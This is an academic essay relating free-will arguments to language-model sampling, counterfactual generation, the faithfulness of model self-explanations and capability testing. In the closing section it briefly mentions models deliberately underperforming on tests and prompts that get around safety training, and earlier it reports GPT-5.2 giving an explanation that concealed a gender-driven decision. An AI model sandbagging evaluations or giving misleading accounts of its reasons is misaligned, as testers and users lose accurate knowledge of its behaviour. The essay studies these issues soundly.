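Van Inwagen's consequence argument, described earlier, was that determinism rules out free will. In 2000 he argued that indeterminism doesn't help either. In his example, Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth. Nothing determines which she will do, and she tells the truth. God then resets the universe to its exact state a minute earlier and lets it run again, and does this a thousand times. Alice lies in some replays and tells the truth in others, and the proportion settles down, perhaps at one half. *Rolling Back the Rollback Argument* (Bernáth and Tőzsér, 2020) quotes van Inwagen's conclusion that anyone who has watched 726 replays will have the "inescapable impression" that the outcome of the next one will be due to chance. The original choice was no different from the replays, so, on this argument, it was due to chance too.

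Buchak (2013), in *Free Acts and Chance*, sets the argument out in steps, which come to this:

1. If Alice's choice is undetermined, the proportion of lies would almost certainly settle on a definite number as the replays continued.
2. If it would, then that number was the probability that she would lie on the actual occasion.
3. An act that has a definite probability beforehand is not free.
4. So if Alice's choice is undetermined, it is not free.

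This argument fits a chatbot better than it fits Alice. Nobody can replay Alice's choice, but anyone can ask the chatbot the same question 726 times, and it will say "yes" about 218 times. We don't need the replays to find the probability, because the software calculates it before each draw. One difference is that an exact replay, with the same random numbers, would give "yes" every time. An operator could remove this difference by taking the random numbers from radioactive decay, but, as with the chess program, real randomness would add no control.

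The repeated runs show how likely each answer is, but not whether the model can say "no" when there is a reason to. A program that ignored the question and said "yes" 30% of the time would produce the same record. To tell the two apart, we have to change the question. Suppose the user adds that, for tax purposes, her state counts any filling in a bread roll as a sandwich, and asks whether a hot dog is one under that rule. If the model's probability of "yes" rises to 95%, the model is responding to a reason, whereas the program would still say "yes" 30% of the time. The evidence of control is therefore the change in probabilities between prompts, since the spread of answers to a single prompt is evidence only of chance.

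### What libertarians say

In this debate, libertarians are people who believe that we have free will and that determinism would rule it out. Bernáth and Tőzsér sort libertarians' replies to van Inwagen into three groups.

Some libertarians accept that free decisions involve chance and deny that this makes them less free. On their view, Alice's decision could end with a chance event in her brain and still be free, as long as her own beliefs, desires and character led to that event in the right way. Mark Balaguer says free decisions must be both undetermined and "appropriately non-random". Chance clearly plays a part in a chatbot's answer. Whether the answer meets the other condition depends on whether anything in the model works as beliefs and desires, and List's test for free will depended on the same question.

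Buchak denies that the proportion of lies has to settle on a fixed value. Van Inwagen relies on the law of large numbers, but this law covers only events that already have a fixed probability, and he is still trying to establish that Alice's lie has one. Nothing in his story rules out Alice lying once, then telling the truth 9 times, then lying 90 times, then telling the truth 900 times, and so on. The proportion of lies would then swing between about 1/11 and 10/11 forever. Buchak suggests that a free act may have no definite probability before the agent acts. This reply may work for Alice, but not for a chatbot whose software has already computed a probability of 0.3.

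Timothy O'Connor thinks an act can have a probability and still be up to the agent. He may have a 0.8 probability of deciding to join his students at the pub, but on each occasion he settles whether he does. Bernáth and Tőzsér reply that if he settles every outcome, he also settles how often he goes, which leaves nothing for the probability to explain. They compare this with two tosses of a fair coin. We expect one head and one tail more often than two heads because two of the four possible series are mixed, but this explains the result only if chance picks the series. This is a good objection to O'Connor, but it doesn't arise for a chatbot, because nothing in its software settles the draw except the random number.

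In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2011), Shabo argues that libertarians cannot plausibly distinguish the undetermined acts they call free from openly randomized outcomes that nobody would call free. A chatbot's sampled answer is an openly randomized outcome, so it is a useful test case. Libertarians need to identify something that Alice has and the chatbot lacks. Indeterminism alone isn't enough, because an operator can make the chatbot's answers undetermined by adding a piece of hardware.

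### Changing the prompt and keeping the luck

People also want to know what a chatbot would have answered if they had asked something slightly different. Suppose the user asked "Is a hot dog a sandwich?" and the model answered "yes". If she had asked "Is a hot dog a *kind of* sandwich?", the probability of "yes" would have been 60%. What would the model have answered then?

One approach is to change the prompt but keep the luck of the actual run. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, independently worked out how to do this. Both use a form of sampling called the Gumbel-max method:

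1. Take the natural logarithm of each token's probability.
2. For each token, draw a separate random number, the noise, from the Gumbel distribution. (A computer can do this by drawing a number *u* evenly between 0 and 1 and calculating −ln(−ln *u*).)
3. Add each token's noise to its logarithm, and choose the token with the highest total.

This procedure chooses each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. The noise is the only random part of the calculation. To find out how the model would have responded to another prompt, we compute the new probabilities, add the *same* noise, and choose the token with the highest total.

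Say the noise was 1.5 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no". With the plain wording, the total for "yes" is ln 0.3 + 1.5 = 0.30, and the total for "no" is ln 0.7 + 0.2 = −0.16, so the model says "yes". With the "kind of" wording, the totals are ln 0.6 + 1.5 = 0.99 and ln 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.72, so it says "yes" again. Any noise that produces "yes" with the plain wording also produces it with the "kind of" wording, because the change in wording raises the total for "yes" and lowers the total for "no". But out of every 70 runs that give "no" with the plain wording, 30 would switch to "yes" with the "kind of" wording.

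Chatzi and colleagues rely on a property called counterfactual stability. Let *P* be a token's probability on the actual prompt and *P′* its probability on the other prompt. If the model actually chose token *t*, then on the other prompt it would not have chosen a different token *t′* unless

*P′*(*t′*) / *P*(*t′*) > *P′*(*t*) / *P*(*t*)

In the example, the ratio is 0.6/0.3 = 2 for "yes" and 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 for "no", so "no" can't replace "yes".

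Keeping the random numbers doesn't guarantee stability if the software samples in another way. A classic method divides a line from 0 to 1 into one stretch per token, in a fixed order, with each stretch as long as the token's probability. It then picks the token whose stretch contains the random number. Suppose the order is "no", "yes", "maybe", with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. A random number of 0.55 picks "yes". If another prompt changes the probabilities to 0.1, 0.35 and 0.55, the same number picks "maybe", even though "yes" gained the most in proportion, because the stretch for "yes" now runs from 0.1 to 0.45.

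### Captain Lyra and Captain Maeve

Chatzi and colleagues tried their method on Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small model with public weights. They asked for a fantasy story about a captain, and the model wrote about Captain Lyra, who finds the legendary Golden Isle, reaches for its treasure and ends up with nothing. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. With new random numbers, the story departed from the original after a few words, and Maeve met a goddess who vanished. With the old random numbers, the story matched the original until Maeve sighted the island, but then she wished for her lost love and he came back alive.

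Both versions used the same random numbers, so the captain's name must have changed the model's probabilities enough to produce the happy ending. With new random numbers, nobody could tell from a single rewrite whether the name or the numbers had changed the plot. Some edits had much less effect. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of Lyra's ship changed only the last few words of the story.

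The researchers also took the answers to 2,000 questions, replaced one token in each, and had the model write the rest again, once with the same random numbers and once with new ones. They then measured how much editing it would take to turn each new remainder into the old one. For both models they tested, the remainders were closer to the originals when the random numbers stayed the same. With the same random numbers, the classic sampling method produced text less similar to the originals than the Gumbel-max method did, but still more similar than text generated with new random numbers.

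In another experiment, the models invented census records. The men and women in Llama's records had the same median income. The researchers then changed each person's sex and had the model rewrite the rest of the record using the same random numbers as before. Most of the men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most of the women's stayed the same or rose. This is evidence that sex influences the incomes the model writes, even though the medians were equal. Like the example of the law student whose race a program changed from 1 to 0, the experiment doesn't show how any real person would have fared.

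Ravfogel and colleagues work backwards from a finished text, without needing a record of the noise. At each step, the token in the text must have had the highest total, so they draw noise at random from the values that would make this true. They mostly change the model rather than the prompt, to find out how a sentence would have read if an edited model had written it. In tests on GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, they found that several common ways of editing a model have unwanted side effects. For example, edits concerning gender also changed unrelated sentences.

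The researchers acknowledge that other causal models would fit a language model's probabilities equally well. They chose this one partly because of a precedent in psychology, Louis Thurstone's 1927 theory that people choose by giving each option a noisy value and picking the highest. Thurstone used normally distributed noise, whereas the researchers use Gumbel noise, which reproduces a language model's probabilities. The precedent makes the method natural to try, but it doesn't show that a particular chatbot's software works this way.

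### Drawing again

Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, proposes a much simpler method, which is to run the model on a different prompt to find out what it might have said in response. The model's actual answer to the original prompt has no bearing on the result.

Beckers uses an example with two prompts and two answers to show why the choice of method matters. The table shows this example with the hot dog figures, assuming 100 equally likely settings of the random numbers. Each machine is deterministic given the setting, and the columns show how many settings lead to each pair of answers.

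| Plain wording | "Kind of" wording | Steady machine | Contrary machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 30 | 0 |
| yes | no | 0 | 30 |
| no | yes | 30 | 60 |
| no | no | 40 | 10 |

Both machines give "yes" in 30 settings with the plain wording and in 60 with the "kind of" wording, so nobody could tell them apart by asking questions. If the user asked the plain question and got "yes", the chance that the "kind of" wording would have given "no" is 0 out of 30, or 0, on the steady machine and 30 out of 30, or 1, on the contrary machine. We can't determine from the model's probabilities which is right. The Gumbel-max method always gives the steady machine's answer here, because it has counterfactual stability.

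Beckers's own method gives 0.4, the ordinary probability of "no" with the "kind of" wording. It treats the chatbot as truly random, with no hidden setting that fixes the answers to both questions at once. In such a causal model, an actual result shows only what happened given the actual inputs, so we keep a variable's actual value if its inputs would have been the same and otherwise draw a new one. Every token in an answer depends on the whole prompt, so changing the prompt means drawing every token again.

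In the earlier example of the declined bet, this rule leaves the coin toss as it was, because the bet is not an input to the toss. The disagreement is about whether a chatbot's random numbers are like that coin toss. In the computer they are, because the generator produces its numbers regardless of the prompt.

Beckers accepts that description of the computer but thinks it is not what people mean by the model. Suppose the software seeds its random numbers with the date and time, and someone ran it on Tuesday. If we keep the actual random numbers, the answer to "what would it have said to another prompt?" may differ from the answer to "what would it have said to another prompt on Wednesday?" Nobody who asks about a chatbot's answer cares about the date in this way. Chatzi and colleagues, and Ravfogel and colleagues, don't follow the actual computer either. They replace the original sampler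 with one that has convenient properties and assume that the model is still the same.

Beckers is right about what most users want to know, and the method works on any chatbot, including those whose weights and random numbers are secret. But if an engineer's software uses the Gumbel-max method and has recorded the noise, a statement about what the software would have output with that noise is true of it, though it answers a narrower question than most people have in mind.

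### Which method helps with explanations?

Counterfactual stability makes it harder to find counterfactual explanations like Ruth's, because they need a different output and stability favours the answer the model actually gave. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that with Gumbel noise, the actual token is always more probable in the imagined case than it would be in a new draw. Beckers gives an extreme example in which a model is equally likely to give any of 1,000 answers to either of two prompts. If it gave answer 1 to the first prompt, stability requires the same answer to the second, whereas a new draw would produce that answer once in a thousand times. Someone looking for a prompt that would have produced a different answer would therefore wrongly reject the second prompt.

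The Gumbel-max method also adds its own bias. In a three-answer example that Beckers takes from other researchers, stability rules out no answers, and a new draw gives two of them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The Gumbel-max method gives them probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65, although nothing about the actual answer justifies the shift.

However, drawing again doesn't by itself make an explanation good. Beckers suggests considering only answers that are very different from the actual one, relative to the change in the prompt, and at least as likely on the new prompt as the actual answer was on the actual prompt. In the hot dog example, "no" meets both conditions, because it is very different from "yes" and its probability of 0.4 with the "kind of" wording is higher than the 0.3 that "yes" had with the plain wording. But "no" had a probability of 0.7 with the plain wording, so the "kind of"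 wording makes "no" less likely and would be a poor explanation of why the user got "yes". To explain a sampled answer, we need to compare how likely that same answer is on the two prompts.

Fixing the random numbers is a better way to measure such a difference. If we try both wordings with the same Gumbel noise, the answers differ in 30 out of 100 runs on average, always changing from "no" to "yes". If we draw the noise separately for each wording, they differ in 54 runs, with 42 changing from "no" to "yes" and 12 from "yes" to "no". Either way, the change of wording adds 30 percentage points to the probability of "yes", but separate draws need about twice as many runs to estimate this equally precisely. Beckers acknowledges this kind of benefit and cites later work by Chatzi's group that uses shared noise to compare the quality of several models with fewer samples. Shared noise also suits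 a writer who wants to change a few words of a draft and keep the rest as close to the original as possible.

### Is sampling a kind of choosing?

Each of these methods treats the draw as luck. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that nothing else in a language model amounts to choice either, so it can't be morally responsible for what it writes. The argument has five steps:

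1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to things.
2. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have no such thoughts and can't regard their outputs as their own.
5. So language models are not morally responsible.

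Keshet explains the second step with a thermometer that shows 22°C. The display is about the temperature only because people read it that way. If it shows the wrong number, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it has not made a mistake. When a person thinks she sees a dog in the yard, her thought is about a dog for her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. In Keshet's view, a model's words are like the display, and random sampling makes them vary but does not give them an author.

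Compatibilists can agree that the draw is not a choice. On the conditional analysis, the model could have said "no" if it would have said "no" had it tried to, and drawing a different random number is not trying. Fischer and Ravizza ask whether the process would have given another result for a good reason, which a random number does not provide. But Keshet would still deny that a model at temperature zero chooses, even though it makes no draws, so the argument has to be about the function that computes the probabilities.

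Keshet says that this function fails even the compatibilists' test, because statistical correlations, rather than responsiveness to reasons, govern what a model does. Under Fischer and Ravizza's test, both can be true of a model. Suppose a user asks whether to go running today, and the model says "yes" 90% of the time. When she mentions that she sprained her ankle yesterday, this falls to 3%, and when she corrects herself to say it was ten years ago, it rises to 89%. If the model responds this way to a wide range of reasons, in a pattern that people can understand, it meets much of their test, even though it learned the pattern from statistics.

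Keshet can reply that the model doesn't recognise the sprain *as* a reason. Fischer and Ravizza require an agent to recognise reasons, but how much this involves is open to dispute. If recognising a reason takes real understanding, Keshet needs a separate argument that models have none, and the paper borrows two. John Searle argued in 1980 that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for understanding, and Stevan Harnad argued in 1990 that symbols defined only by other symbols have no meaning of their own. Both arguments are controversial, and both would apply equally to a program that never sampled.

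The paper's account of training is also incomplete. Keshet describes models that learn to predict the next token of human text and never sample while they learn. That is only the first stage for most current chatbots. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model samples whole answers, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. So training can favour answers because they are good, not only because people often write them. Keshet could still object that the standard of a good answer belongs to the developers, not the model.

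The case for denying ownership is stronger. Fischer and Ravizza also require the process to be the agent's own, and Keshet notes that a model may say in one context that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. People contradict themselves too, and a model that sees both statements in one conversation can withdraw one of them. But when the user asks for a new answer about the hot dog, the software normally removes the old answer before the model runs again. The model then has no access to its earlier "yes" when it answers "no", so it hasn't changed its mind.

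## A model asked what would have changed its answer

If a language model had assessed Ruth's loan application, she could simply ask it what would have changed the decision, and it might reply that it would have said yes if her income had been €55,000. The model generates that sentence like any other, so nothing guarantees that it is true. But anyone who can use the model can test it:

1. Give the model an input and record its answer.
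2. Ask it for the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different answer.
3. Make that change and give the model the new input in a fresh session, without the earlier conversation.
4. Check whether the answer changes, and whether a smaller change would have been enough.

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) introduced an early version of this test and found that results depended heavily on the model and the task. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as decisive, because sampling can change both the answer and the explanation.

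### Does the answer change?

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion weights on six datasets. When the task was to judge whether a film review was positive, six of the models succeeded at least 84% of the time in revising the review so that their own answer changed as intended. On school maths problems, the best model succeeded 13% of the time.

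In one of the maths problems, someone fills a box with 2 pounds of jelly beans, adds brownies until the weight triples, adds 2 more pounds of jelly beans, and doubles the weight with gummy worms. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 16. The researchers then told it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. It changed the first 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, but the model answered 26 in a fresh session. This is partly a failure of arithmetic, so it is weak evidence about self-knowledge.

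Predicting whether someone in census data earns more than $50,000 is a better test, because a revision succeeds if it changes the model's prediction, whatever the person really earns. The success rate ranged from 6% to 100% among the six models that produced enough revisions to judge.

Mistral Small, with 24 billion weights, never succeeded on the maths problems in a fresh session, but appeared to succeed 86% of the time when it could still see the earlier conversation. Presumably it was often repeating the number the researchers had asked for.

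Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' figures mostly show larger models doing better, although the researchers write that smaller models tended to. With the plain request at temperature zero, the larger model did better in 12 of the 18 comparisons between two models from the same developer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found a clear effect of size in ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion weights, changed its own answer 3% of the time, and the largest, with 70 billion, did so 82% of the time. Across all the study's tests, doubling a model's size added about 12 percentage points.

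They also had the model first list the words that had led to its answer and then change only those. The edits overlapped more with the words that human annotators had marked as important, which made the explanations look more sensible to people. But the explanations were no more accurate, since the edits did not change the answer more reliably.

Even a high success rate on film reviews doesn't show that a model knows much about itself. In an example from the researchers' instructions, the original review calls a film dull and predictable, and the revision calls it engaging and enjoyable. Almost any reader would call the first review negative and the second positive, so a person or another model could have written the revision without knowing anything about the model under test.

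### True but uninformative

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model that approves the same applications. Ruth, who earns €30,000, has one year in her job and has missed one payment, asks what would have changed the answer. The model replies that it would have approved the loan if she had earned €100,000, had ten years in her job and had never missed a payment. The bank enters these figures in a fresh session, and the model approves the loan. The old formula would give these figures a score of 20 + 30 − 0 = 50, five times what an applicant needs.

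The explanation is true, but Ruth learns almost nothing from it. A bank that looked only at income would probably approve that application too, as would one that looked only at time in the job or one that used the same formula with a cut-off of 40.

We can measure how far the explanation overshoots with Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results. Suppose incomes range from 0 to €100,000, years employed from 0 to 10 and missed payments from 0 to 5. The changes in the model's explanation have a distance of (0.7 + 0.9 + 0.2)/3 = 0.6. The smallest change that would have changed the answer is 1.67 more years in the job, which has a distance of 0.167/3, or about 0.06. So the explanation overshoots by about 0.54, on a scale where 1 means that every feature changes by its full range.

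A model can also err in the other direction. If it told Ruth that an income of €35,000 would have been enough, it would be wrong, because the score would be 7 + 3 − 4 = 6. This mistake could do more harm, since Ruth might find a slightly better-paid job and apply again.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found both faults in seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each case had only two to four features, with at most 1,936 combinations of values. The researchers asked each model about every combination, so they knew the smallest change that would alter its prediction.

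When simply asked for a counterfactual explanation, o3 always gave one that changed its prediction, but its explanations overshot on average by 0.16 for incomes, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked what would have made a house cost more than $1.5 million, o3 answered 46% of the time with the largest house in the data, which had five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Across all the models and tasks, only 3% of explanations gave the smallest possible change.

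When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models often proposed changes too small to alter the prediction. On the income task, the share of explanations that changed the prediction fell from an average of 97% to 36%. Those that worked were much closer to the minimum, but no model found a smallest change more than 32% of the time on any task.

The same standard applies in medicine. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models, notes that an explanation may be of no clinical use if the diagnosis changes only after an implausible or excessive change to the patient's details. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text remained, but they didn't know the smallest edit that would have worked, so their results don't settle whether larger models have stopped overshooting.

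### Why the models miss

The models' predictions were stable enough to explain. Llama 3.3 70B gave nearly the same predictions about income across 50 wordings of the question, except for people close to its dividing line. Of its failed explanations, 91% failed under all 50 wordings. Difficulty judging distances doesn't explain the results, because the reasoning models almost always identified which of four cases was closest to a given one.

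The models did not predict their own behaviour. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces from the house-price task. The model compared the sizes of different changes correctly, but it did not check whether they would alter its own prediction, and it often referred to the decision boundary of some outside model. Detailed instructions to predict its own behaviour raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. The researchers suggest that training is the cause, because it rewards a model for knowledge about the world but never for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

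### Do the explanations help anyone predict the model?

An explanation that doesn't locate the dividing line may still describe roughly what a model cares about. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted how it would answer a question about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure of success was

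(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanations removed 30% of the errors (0.06/0.20). Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the share removed ranged from 11% to 37% across models.

But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. The gender of the victims changed its decision, but its explanation didn't mention gender.

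People may get less from such explanations than models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. With GPT-4's explanation of its answer to a related question, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain that could easily be chance with 700 questions. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 1-to-5 scale. Users are probably worse off if an explanation makes them more confident but no more accurate.

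### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

Mayne and colleagues (2026) also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The replacements helped the predictors slightly less, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points on the same measure. The researchers take this as evidence that models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

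*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no such evidence. The researchers looked for odd behaviour in real conversations and edited the prompts to find its cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 runs. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

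They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of such edits. They trained each model separately on data about itself and on data about the other model. When both models were trained on the same data about one of them, that model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model predicted it.

These results are compatible. A model's explanation can help an outsider who has seen it give only one answer and so knows little about its criteria, but it may add nothing for someone who has learned from many examples of the model's behaviour. Either way, the bank should rerun Ruth's application with the proposed change before telling her that the change would have helped.

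### Responding to a reason and reporting it

A model that gives a wrong counterfactual explanation can still have responded to the relevant reasons. Llama 3.3 70B had a fairly sharp boundary between people it predicted would earn more than $50,000 and those it predicted would not. It responded consistently to changes in age and education, but couldn't correctly identify the boundary. A wrong explanation also doesn't count against the claim that the model would have answered differently. Whether an income of €55,000 would have changed Ruth's result depends on how the model handles an application with that income, not on the explanation it gives her.

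Training can bring a model's explanations closer to its behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to say whether its answer would change if they removed something from the prompt, such as a hint suggesting an answer. All the training examples described an earlier version of the model, and the model's behaviour shifted a little during training. On multiple-choice questions with hints where the old and new versions behaved differently, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time.

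This happened only when training also kept the model's behaviour close to the original. In that model, changes to internal activations that shifted the answer also tended to shift the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. This suggests that the model had come to use some of the same computation for both. Without the constraint on behaviour, the correlation was 0.53, and the explanations described the original model better than the trained one.

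### People misreport their reasons too

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. As *Stranger than Fiction* describes, they asked shoppers to choose between four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the rightmost pair, but when asked why, they gave reasons other than its position. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means answering a question without knowing the answer and without intending to deceive. GPT-5.2's explanation about active measures looks similar from the outside.

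Researchers disagree about how much the stocking experiment shows about self-knowledge. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of it rest on a mistake about what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper might correctly report that she thought one pair felt softer without knowing that its position made her think so.

People also do well at some tasks of this kind. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, which differed in nine attributes, and then report how much weight they had given each attribute. On average, their reports correlated at 0.80 or 0.86 with the weights that best fitted their choices of homes, and at 0.57 for films. Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices.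 Many participants had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were only slightly lower without these participants.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on GPT-4o in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained it on the choices of 100 imaginary people, such as Macbeth choosing a flat, each with randomly chosen preference weights that the training examples never stated. The weights GPT-4o reported correlated at 0.54 with the weights it actually used, and further training in accurate reporting raised this to 0.74. General knowledge doesn't explain the result, because the original GPT-4o's reports correlated at only 0.10 with those weights.

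An accurate report can still come from inference. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* points out that people have everyday theories about how their minds work, and can use them to describe a mental process correctly without conscious access to it.

People and models were tested differently, so these results don't show that they are equally good at explaining themselves. Someone who chose a flat mainly for its low rent may know that rent mattered most without knowing exactly how high it would have had to be for her to choose another. The 2025 tests by Mayne and colleagues required models to know that kind of threshold, and a fair comparison would require the same of people.

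### Does responsibility need self-knowledge?

Suppose a manager keeps rejecting applicants because of their foreign accents but sincerely believes she is judging their experience, so she can't report the real reason. Most people would still hold her responsible, though some would blame her less if she had no way of discovering the bias.

Fischer and Ravizza's test of reasons-responsiveness gives the same result, because it doesn't require the agent to describe how it decides. A model that responds to income in a sensible pattern therefore does equally well on this test whether or not it can report what income would have been enough.

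Their other requirement, that the process be the agent's own, does involve some self-knowledge. In *Responsibility and Control*, an agent makes a process its own partly by seeing itself as the source of what it does. The manager meets this condition even though she is wrong about her reasons. It is unclear whether DeepSeek-R1 70B does, because it wrote about its own predictions as if another model had made them. This is weak evidence, since the wording of a reasoning trace may not reflect how the model works. Accurate explanations alone wouldn't settle the question either, because an outside model can learn to predict the same behaviour without being its source.

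Holding someone responsible often also involves asking her to justify what she did and to do better, and she needs to know her reasons to do that. Once the manager learns about her bias, she can have someone replace the interview recordings with transcripts. If GPT-5.2 promised to ignore gender in future, a user would have to swap the men and the women again and see whether the answer changed before relying on the promise.

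## A model that fails a test and passes on another try

Suppose a tester gives a language model a maths competition problem and it answers wrongly. She runs it again with new random numbers, and it answers correctly. Was the model able to solve the problem the first time? Developers and governments use such tests to find out what models can do, including dangerous things, and a tester who stops after one run may wrongly report that a model can't do something.

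Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, answer with a version of the conditional analysis. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". More exactly:

*A model is able to do X if and only if, under some background conditions, it reliably does X on those test questions where aiming at X is the best explanation of its output.*

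### What counts as trying

Harding and Sharadin work out what an output is aimed at by changing the question and checking whether the answer changes. Suppose the question is "What is 23 + 34?" and the model answers 57. If it is trying to add, the answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the user asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". Suppose a user then writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" before the question. The model still answers 57, which is correct, but it would also answer 57 if the sum were 24 + 34. Following the instruction explains this output better than adding does, so the correct answer is no evidence that the model can add.

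A model can also try and fail. If it answers 56 to both wordings and 59 when 23 is changed to 24, it passes the test for trying but gets every sum wrong.

Separating attempts from other outputs can change a score a great deal. Suppose a model is given 100 sums. In 60 cases it ignores the sum and writes more exam questions, and in the other 40 it tries to add and gets 38 right. An ordinary test gives it 38%. Harding and Sharadin's procedure discards the outputs that aren't attempts, so it gives 95%. Similarly, if a model deliberately underperforms on a test, its failures don't show that it lacks the ability, because it wasn't trying. A tester could abuse the procedure by dismissing every wrong answer as a non-attempt, which would give any model full marks. Harding and Sharadin therefore want testers to decide in advance how they will identify attempts.

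A model can get a perfect score on a test without having the general ability the test is meant to measure. In one example, Kevin sorts Ming vases from forgeries perfectly, but only because he has seen them all before and remembers the labels. He would be useful to an auction house that handled only those vases, but he can't detect forgeries in general. Test questions may likewise have appeared in a language model's training data, so a tester needs new ones.

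Changing the question doesn't always settle what a model is trying to do. Two different processes may give the same outputs under all conditions. In a task such as translation, researchers can change little in the text without changing something relevant to the task. Harding and Sharadin suggest that in such cases researchers may have to examine the computation inside the model.

### What a tester may change

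On this account, the model is the mathematical function with its weights. Everything around it is a background condition, including the prompt, the sampling method and the software that splits text into tokens. The definition requires the model to succeed reliably under some conditions, not all, so a tester should look for the ones under which the model performs best. Two models may need different prompts for a fair comparison, much as two people may need different glasses for a reading test.

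The space a model has for its answer is another such condition. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, limited each answer to about 4,000 tokens and picked problems on which a group of models did worse than versions with further training. The original models got 44% of these problems right under that limit. With 64,000 tokens and the same weights, they got 80%. Many of their failures were therefore poor evidence that they couldn't solve the problems.

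Harding and Sharadin think that worked examples in a prompt get the model to attempt the right task, while asking it to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed. A prompt can also contain the answer, but the condition about trying rules this case out, because a model that copies the answer isn't trying to work it out.

Jaster's success view also counts only attempts, but it measures how often they succeed across all the relevant situations. Suppose one prompt in ten thousand makes a model reliably explain how to pick a certain lock. Harding and Sharadin's definition counts the model as able to explain it. On the success view, the verdict depends on whether the other 9,999 prompts are relevant. They are relevant if we want to know what an ordinary customer will get from the model, but much less so if we want to know what a determined burglar could get.

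### Old objections to the new version

The conditional analysis failed for Lehrer's man because he couldn't bring himself to choose a red sweet. Harding and Sharadin consider a similar case, in which training has worked so well that no prompt gets a model to try to write hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems wrong to say it is able to write hate speech. They say they could adopt Mandelkern's repair, which requires some "practically available" action, and they propose a way to measure availability. An action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that performs it. Nobody had such a measure for Lehrer's man, but it makes availability a matter of degree, so somebody still has to decide how likely the model must be to produce the text before the action counts as available.

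Real safety training is less thorough. Users keep finding prompts that get around it, so Harding and Sharadin think it mostly changes how often a model tries to do harmful things and leaves its ability to do them in place.

A program that prints random tokens raises a different problem, similar to the case of Betty in her coma. It never tries to add, so it never tries and fails, and it literally satisfies the definition. Harding and Sharadin clearly don't want this result, since they use such a program as an example of something with hardly any abilities. They warn testers to be wary when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, but the definition would be better if it required the model to try on a wide range.

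They treat a content filter as a mask, like packing that keeps a fragile glass from breaking without making it less fragile. If a filter blocks every harmful answer, the model still has the ability to produce such answers, but the system made up of the model and the filter does not.

### One success in 256 tries

Researchers often measure what a model can do by giving it many tries. The measure *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* answers to a problem is right. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

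pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

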